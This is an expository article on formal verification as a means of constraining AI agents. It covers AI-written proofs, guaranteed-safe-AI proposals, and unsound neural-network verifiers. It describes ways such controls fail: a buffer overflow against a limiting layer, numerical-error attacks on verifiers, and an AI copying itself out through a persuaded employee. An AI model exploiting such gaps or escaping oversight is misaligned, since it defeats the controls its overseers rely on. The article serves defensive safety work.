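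The properties are narrow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that they cover 239 entry points and establish that each test program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. So a decompressor that always returned an empty file might pass. The proofs apply to a model of the processor and operating system. OpenNET lists problems with multithreading, dynamic linking (loading shared code when a program starts) and misbehaving hardware among the risks the proofs leave out.

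A proof of this kind would still be valuable for a limiting layer. An agent might send the layer a malformed request that overflows a buffer and lets the agent take control, and proving memory safety rules out that attack. But the proof would not show that the layer refuses forbidden actions. To prove that, somebody has to write down the rule, and there is no existing fuzz test to convert.

Claude proved that a few programs meet fuller specifications. One proof shows that the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib compression format follows the published standard. Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it matches a formal description of Python's behavior. An interpreter like this could serve as a limiting layer, since it determines what an agent's code can do. To check the interpreter against the standard version of Python, the team ran 1.7 million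 random programs on both and got the same results for 99.95%. The remaining 850 or so were all known edge cases.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) proves deeper properties of code from a single library, libsignal, which implements the encryption used by the messaging app Signal. One property is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a device's current keys still cannot read earlier messages. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and descriptions of the processor. People guided the agent that wrote the specifications, while the agents that searched for proofs worked on their own.

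The project took four weeks, according to a news report quoted in Schneier's *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (2026). The system identified known flaws in older versions of Signal, which suggests that its specifications were strict enough to catch real mistakes. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) notes that the proofs cover a small test program for one-to-one messaging, not all of libsignal.

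Neither project verified a layer around an AI agent. Still, a layer with a few simple commands could well be smaller than these programs, so proving it correct is probably no longer most of the work. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to writing specifications and choosing models and assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification services, but the Signal project fits their description, since the specifications were the part that needed human help.

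### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

Some researchers hope that proofs can reach much further, to the effects of AI on the physical world. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue that mathematical proof is humanity's most powerful tool for controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI), because even a superintelligent system cannot do what is provably impossible. In one of their scenarios, terrorists use AI to design a virus, order its DNA from a laboratory and spread it with drones. *Provably Safe Systems* proposes that the machines used at every stage require a proof of safety. Chips would run only certified programs, and neither DNA synthesizers nor drones would start without a proof.

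Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) set out a general framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It has three parts:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, including what is uncertain.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a certificate that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model.

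Closed-loop verification of the drone is a small example. The world model is the equation with its bound on the wind, and the specification is that the drone stays within a meter of the marker.

Critics object that a proof applies to symbols, while the promised guarantees concern physical events. For the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool to check part of the landing system's design for every legal input. The result did not cover the descent through the atmosphere, or even the possibility of a defective transistor in the computer. Mars missions have historically failed about half the time, and one estimate attributes about 20% of the risk to computer and software faults. By that estimate, eliminating those faults would lower the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%. Similarly, nobody sells a self-driving car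 with a proof that it will not crash, although such a proof would clearly be valuable.

For many of the most serious threats, the necessary world model doesn't exist. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest proving that the risk of harmful uses of a given DNA sequence stays below a conservative bound. But a model that could predict precisely what an unfamiliar virus does to people would have to cover the human body over weeks or years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

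A world model doesn't have to be precise, as long as it includes whatever actually happens. The drone's model included every wind of up to 0.05 meters per second without forecasting any of them. Structural engineers likewise design a bridge for a maximum load instead of predicting the traffic. The framework allows this by requiring the world model to represent uncertainty. However, an imprecise model is useful only if it still excludes the harm. For an unfamiliar genome, nobody knows a simple set of outcomes that is certain to include the true one and includes no epidemic.

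Another answer is to change the specification. A DNA synthesizer could refuse any sequence not on an approved list, and proving that it does so would require no biology. Biologists would still have to decide what belongs on the list, and they could be wrong. The machine would also refuse the sequence for every new vaccine until someone had reviewed it. This accepts false alarms in return for soundness, as over-approximation usually does, and that may be worthwhile for a machine that could produce a pandemic virus.

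Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that testing is inadequate against an adversary, who may find a dangerous input that the testers missed. This is a good reason to want a guarantee, but it doesn't show that one is possible. An adversary also makes a guarantee harder to obtain, because they can look for events that the world model leaves out.

A system can watch for some of these omissions while it runs. If a gust moves the drone by 0.2 meters, its measured position may fall outside the predicted set. If it does, the assumption about the wind must be false, and the drone can switch to a backup plan such as landing. This limits the damage from a bad model when the failure is gradual and visible, but it wouldn't help with a virus that shows its effects only after release.

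The objections are strong against near-term proofs about physical and social outcomes. Proofs have become easier to produce, which makes the verifier far more practical than it was in 2023 but has done little to improve the world model. The objections do not rule out guarantees about digital actions, including some that Tegmark and Omohundro want. For example, a verified layer could keep an AI system from copying itself over a network, but not from persuading an employee to carry a copy out of the building.

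### Preventing an action and achieving a goal

A limiting layer can guarantee that an agent never takes a particular action if that action passes through the layer, but it cannot guarantee that the agent achieves a goal, because it only removes options. For example, an agent that does nothing obeys every prohibition in the earlier table, including the one about misleading customers, but fails to answer any customers.

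The drone analysis does prove that the drone achieves something. The drone is certain to come within half a meter of the marker within two seconds, because every position in the set computed for that time is within 0.48 meters of it. The proof needs a bound on the wind as well as on the network's behavior, whereas a clamp on the motors would hold in any wind. If the wind could shift the drone by a full meter each second, the same calculation would allow it to be 1.6 meters away after one second, and the proof would fail.

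Designers can combine the two by giving the layer a simple backup controller. Whenever the agent's next action could lead to a state from which the backup might fail to land the drone, the layer blocks the action and the backup takes over. The drone therefore always has a way to land, however badly the agent flies. The proof has to cover the layer and the backup but not the agent, though it still depends on a model of the air. The method suits goals that a simple, verifiable controller can achieve, such as landing. No such controller exists for writing good software or finding a cure, so a predecessor still needs benchmarks for those goals.

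Prohibitions also differ in how much of the world they depend on. "The agent never pays out more than $100" depends only on the layer's own records. "The agent never causes an overdraft" also depends on what other people withdraw from the account, and "the agent never ruins a customer" depends on the customer's whole financial life. The practical course is to prove the first and argue for the other two separately, using evidence about customers and banks that a proof about the program can't supply.

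## Whether the verifier itself can be trusted

A proof that an agent never pays out more than $100 is only as reliable as the program that produced it. Soundness theorems apply to verification methods as described on paper. Programmers implement those methods in thousands of lines of code, and the code may accept a successor that the method would reject.

Such a fault matters more in a verifier than in most software, because designers search for successors that the verifier accepts. Each time they resubmit a rejected successor, they have another chance to hit the fault, whereas resubmitting to a sound verifier is harmless. Certified training carries a similar risk, since it tunes a network to get better bounds and may well end up exploiting any bug that makes them look better than they are.

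### Real numbers and machine numbers

Most proofs about neural networks treat weights and activations as real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and adds 1000, 4 and 4. Going from left to right, it rounds 1004 to 1000, adds the second 4 and rounds to 1000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1008 and rounds to 1010. A proof that the sum never exceeds its exact value of 1008 is correct for real numbers, but the machine can return 1010.

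Graphics processors split long sums among many units, and the order in which they combine the parts can vary between runs. *TAO* (2025) also lists merging several operations into one and changes in scheduling as causes of variation. For ordinary networks, the resulting differences are usually tiny and matter only close to a limit. But *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) showed that they were enough to make two verifiers unsound, and gave an efficient way to find examples.

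*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes theoretical soundness, which concerns the network computed with exact arithmetic, from practical soundness, which concerns the network as it runs. Its authors deliberately built image classifiers whose behavior depends on the precision or order of the arithmetic. With the same weights, a classifier could get 98.11% of test images right in one computing environment and 0.11% in another. Sometimes changing how many images the computer processed at once was enough to change a classifier's behavior.

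The researchers then tried eight verifiers in ten configurations. Every configuration missed the altered behavior in at least two of four tests. In one of those two, the behavior never appeared in the environments the researchers tried, so a verifier that accounted for the environment could reasonably have ignored it. In the other, it appeared whenever the network ran at a different precision. Using exact arithmetic in the verifier would not have helped, because it would still have analyzed the network as computed without rounding, rather than the network as it runs.

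Rounding inside the verifier is a separate problem. An earlier attack by Zombori and colleagues exploits numerical errors in the optimization solvers that some verifiers use. Szász and colleagues repeated the attack, and it fooled three of the eight verifier configurations that returned a result.

Rounding even makes it hard to say which of two disagreeing verifiers is right. Earlier verification contests accepted a counterexample if it violated the specification to within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both answers could count as correct. Under the 2026 rules, which Ladner and colleagues describe, the input must meet the specification exactly. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that reported the counterexample still gets its points, but the organizers don't penalize other tools for reporting a proof.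 The organizers check counterexamples by running the network in one fixed software environment, and they acknowledge that this computation is rounded too.

### Wrong rules and plain bugs

Apart from rounding errors, a verifier can be wrong because its designers chose an unsound transfer function or programmed a sound one incorrectly. Singh and colleagues give an example of a programming mistake that produces no error message. Verifiers often multiply a list of *n* numbers by a table with *n* rows and *n* columns. Take the list (1, 2) and a table filled with 1s. Matching the list to the columns gives two rows of (1, 2), while matching it to the rows gives (1, 1) and (2, 2). Standard libraries choose between these by a fixed rule, so the result may not be the one the calculation requires.

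The verifier may also prove the wrong statement. The contest's original specification format had no precise grammar, so each team wrote its own program to read it, and the tools differed slightly in what they accepted. A new version with a formal grammar came into use in 2026.

False proofs are hard to notice because a tool that reports a proof usually supplies nothing to check, whereas a tool that reports a violation supplies an input that anyone can run. The contest mostly relies on other tools to expose a false proof by finding a counterexample. In 2023, Marabou reported proofs for every query about the contest's vision transformers, and no participant could refute any of them. The results later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

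The scoring discourages guessing but doesn't rule it out. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so guessing "proved" raises the expected score if the guess is right more than 15 times in 16. One 2026 entrant, SobolBox, bases its proofs on sampled outputs, and its developer calls them "high-confidence but unsound."

In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built a test that doesn't depend on other tools. They trained 26 small networks with 206 planted counterexamples that strong attack programs fail to find, so any proof for one of these cases must be false. They also included ordinary cases so that developers couldn't assume every property was false. The table gives the results for each verifier in its worse setting.

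| Verifier | Planted cases it could analyze | False proofs | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 206 | 10 | faulty bounds for average pooling |
| NeuralSAT | 206 | 10 | the same fault |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 206 | 29 | unknown, possibly an external solver |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 186 | 0 | |
| PyRAT | 186 | 0 | |

Average pooling replaces each small window of values with its average. The pooling code was written for windows that each start where the last one ends, and it gave wrong bounds without warning when windows overlapped. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both used this code from the same library, so comparing their answers might not have revealed the mistake. The library's developers fixed it after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases.

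A score of zero false proofs is weaker evidence than it looks, because a verifier also reports none when it runs out of time. On the simplest convolutional networks, PyRAT proved 25% of the ordinary cases and α,β-CROWN proved 45%.

### Rounding outward

*Outward rounding* accounts for the verifier's own rounding errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1000 gives the interval [1000, 1010], and adding another 4 gives [1000, 1020], which contains the exact sum, 1008. The intervals get slightly wider at each step, which can cause a few extra false alarms.

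Szász and colleagues prove that these intervals also cover the deployed network's result if the verifier uses the same precision and adds numbers in the same order as the network. If the order is unknown or varies, the intervals may miss that result. Choosing an obvious order, such as adding the largest numbers first, doesn't solve the problem, and the researchers suspect that finding an order that gives the lowest or highest possible result is NP-hard.

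A looser bound avoids the search. By standard error analysis, adding *n* numbers in any order gives an error of at most about *n* − 1 times the relative rounding error times the sum of the numbers' absolute values. In the three-digit example, this is 2 × 0.5% × 1008, or about 10, which covers both 1000 and 1010. In single precision, the margin for a thousand numbers is about 0.006% of the sum of their absolute values. That would rarely matter for an ordinary network, but it could be enormous for one whose output depends on huge numbers almost canceling. A checker that included the margin would correctly reject such a network. The checker would also have to include errors from every other operation and would need a new analysis for any library that computes a layer by a different formula.

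Designers could instead make the deployed computation repeatable by using libraries that always add in the same order. *TAO* notes that this slows the computation considerably and takes considerable engineering effort. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a set number of digits after the point, as another way to bound the error.

Few verifiers seem to account for all this. PyRAT's developers state that it is sound under floating-point arithmetic on ordinary processors. But ten of the thirteen tools in the 2026 contest ran on machines with graphics processors, which are the fastest but make the order of addition hardest to control.

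### Proving an analyzer correct once

Testing an analyzer misses some faults, so some researchers prove its code correct instead. The best-known example is Verasco, an analyzer for C programs that Jacques-Henri Jourdan, Xavier Leroy and colleagues presented in 2015. A proof checked by the proof assistant Coq shows that if Verasco raises no alarm, the program has no run-time errors, such as reading past the end of an array. Verasco works with CompCert, a C compiler that also has a machine-checked proof, so the guarantee extends to the compiled program. Most neural network verifiers have no comparable proof that their results hold for the code that runs on a graphics processor.

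The proof took a lot of work. Verasco's code, specifications and proofs take up about 34,000 lines of Coq, and adding a new abstract domain requires a new proof. Verasco handles most of the C language but excludes recursion and run-time memory allocation, and its developers tried it mainly on small programs.

In April 2025, Singh and colleagues published ProveSound, a tool that automates part of this work for neural networks. A user writes the transfer functions in a small specialized language. ProveSound then builds a symbolic piece of network that can represent the relevant part of any real network, and uses a solver to check whether any values could violate the soundness condition. The table shows how long the solver took for three existing methods.

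| Transfer function | Intervals | DeepPoly | Zonotopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.5 seconds | 1.5 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| Product of two neurons | 1.2 seconds | 2.1 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| Maximum of up to 10 neurons | 4 seconds | 3.3 minutes | 6.1 minutes |
| Weighted sum of up to 2,048 neurons | 9 minutes | 15 minutes | 14 minutes |

A predecessor would need to run this proof only once per rule, however many successors it checks. The 15-minute proof covers networks with any number of layers, as long as no layer has more than 2,048 neurons. The tool also found errors that the researchers inserted at random, usually within seconds, though it took up to half an hour for some rules.

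These proofs are especially useful when developers modify an existing method. An implementation may work backwards through only some of the layers to save time, or reuse old bounds, and the original proof on paper doesn't cover such changes. Singh and colleagues wrote two variants of DeepPoly with such shortcuts and proved each of their main rules sound in under three seconds.

ProveSound does not handle the sigmoid and tanh activation functions, because the queries it sends to the solver may then become undecidable. Its proofs also assume real-number arithmetic and cover the rules rather than the code that applies them. A proof that the written rule was correct could therefore have missed the average-pooling fault. Neuton, a program by Singh and colleagues, turns such rules into code for whole layers. It narrows this gap because it comes with a proof that the translation preserves the rules'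 meaning. The translator's own code, the numerical library and the hardware still have to work correctly.

The same approach can cover a whole verifier for one kind of property. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) cites a formally verified certifier of neural network robustness.

### Certificates

Checking each answer is often easier than proving that a large verifier always answers correctly. The verifier outputs a proof of each answer, called a certificate, and a small separate program checks it. The verifier can then contain bugs, because a wrong proof will fail the check.

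The network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with *x* between −1 and 1, gives a simple example. Let *r* and *s* be the outputs of the two neurons, and suppose that *y* must stay below 1.5. A violation would have to satisfy three inequalities:

> r ≤ (1 + x)/2
> s ≤ (1 − x)/2
> r + s ≥ 1.5

Adding the first two gives r + s ≤ 1, which contradicts the third. The certificate only has to list the inequalities and mark which ones to add. For a large network, a solver might search a long time for the right combination, but checking it takes only multiplication and addition. The checker can use exact fractions, so no rounding error enters the proof.

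The checker must also confirm that the inequalities describe the network. If the verifier used branch and bound, the certificate needs a contradiction for every piece and evidence that the pieces cover all inputs. Twenty successive splits can produce about a million pieces, so certificates can become very large. Zhou and colleagues point out that existing proof-producing verifiers are tied to one underlying verifier, so they can't check the answers of most other tools. A certificate about exact arithmetic also does not account for rounding in the deployed network.

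The certificate for an interval analysis is even simpler. It is the final result, which a single pass through the loop can confirm. If the transfer functions and the comparison are correct, this check cannot accept a wrong range, even if there is a bug in the widening or the order of iteration.

### Language models as authors and as analyzers

This separation between finding an answer and checking it determines how safely AI can help. When Gu and colleagues had language models propose transfer functions, their main example was HardSigmoid, an activation function that is 0 below −3, 1 above 3 and a straight line in between. The system works in a loop:

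1. The model proposes several rules in ProveSound's language.
2. An ordinary program checks them for errors such as undefined names, and a second model tries to repair any it finds.
3. ProveSound either proves that a rule is sound for every possible input description or finds a counterexample.
4. If no rule is sound, the system scores how far each one is from being sound. The best rule and its counterexamples go into the next prompt.

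The model can misinterpret the task, or even deliberately propose a false rule, without affecting soundness, because the solver must prove every rule the system accepts. A poor model can only waste time or produce a useless rule. For example, "the output is between 0 and 1" is always true of HardSigmoid, so it would pass the soundness check but provide very little information.

In *Can LLMs Formally Reason as Abstract Interpreters for Program Analysis?*, Mitchell, Kim and colleagues (2025) had four language models perform interval analysis themselves on 22 small C programs. The models were given instructions for the analysis, including joins and widening, and had to give a range for every variable at each point in the program. With the better of two prompting methods, Gemini 2.0 Flash produced entirely sound ranges for 20 programs, GPT-4o for 13, and the other two models for ten or fewer.

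The models' mistakes included skipping widening, applying steps in the wrong order, and sometimes giving a final range that their own steps did not support. Two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, did better on a selection of four harder programs, getting three entirely right. On the fourth, which had six nested loops, o1 found sound ranges at no more than 10 of 33 points, while R1 found 31 with one prompt and only 8 with the other.

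These models are long out of date, and current ones would probably make far fewer mistakes. The contest verifier Vibecheck shows how much has changed, since its developers built it mostly with Anthropic's later model Claude Opus 4.8. But a model's output is still not a proof, even if the model rarely makes mistakes. Approval from a model that is right 99.9% of the time is strong evidence, but as with testing, the remaining risk adds up over a long line of successors.

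The same model is safe to use once a checker has examined its answer. Mitchell and colleagues used a conventional program verifier to check the models' ranges. A predecessor could also treat the ranges as guesses and accept only those that pass. The simplest check assumes a range holds before a single pass through each loop and tests whether it still holds afterwards. This check would also reject some ranges that are true but too imprecise to pass. Code written by a model needs similar checking, and the contest did not require a proof that Vibecheck's code is sound.

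### What remains to be trusted

Each remedy reduces the code that people have to trust, but none eliminates it, and all of them rely on a processor. Users of a certificate have to trust the checker. Users of Verasco have to trust the core of Coq, the formal description of C, and the software that turns the Coq development into a running program.

A prover cannot remove this dependence by approving itself, because a strong enough consistent system cannot prove its own soundness, and a broken prover might approve anything. Jared Davis's theorem prover Milawa (2009) shows how much self-verification can still achieve. Milawa starts with a proof checker of under 2,000 lines that accepts only elementary steps of logic. Such proofs are extremely long, so Davis wrote a more capable checker that accepts larger steps. Before Milawa switches to it, the first checker verifies a proof that every statement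 the new one accepts as proved also has an elementary proof. The new checker then approves a still more capable one, and so on.

Milawa's final prover is much more convenient than its first checker but can prove nothing that the first checker could not. Löb's theorem is therefore no obstacle, because Milawa proves only that each new checker agrees with the old rules, not that those rules yield only truths. The equivalent for a predecessor AI is to replace a checker with a faster one that accepts nothing new.

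Trust in each of Milawa's later checkers therefore depends on the original one. If the original checker accepted a false step, it might also accept a false proof about its replacement. Davis and Magnus Myreen later addressed this with a different prover, HOL4, whose logic is strong enough to prove Milawa's logic sound. They proved that the original checker follows Milawa's logic correctly, and extended the proof down to the machine code of the system that runs it. The result still assumes that HOL4's core is correct and that the hardware behaves as the formal model of the processor describes.

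At that point people have to rely on other evidence. They can read a short checker line by line, and they can run a certificate through several checkers on different hardware, so that a false proof is accepted only if they all fail to catch it. The checkers need to be independent of each other. The verifiers α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT were not fully independent, because they shared pooling code. Checkers written by the same language model may not be independent either, since the model could make the same mistake in each.
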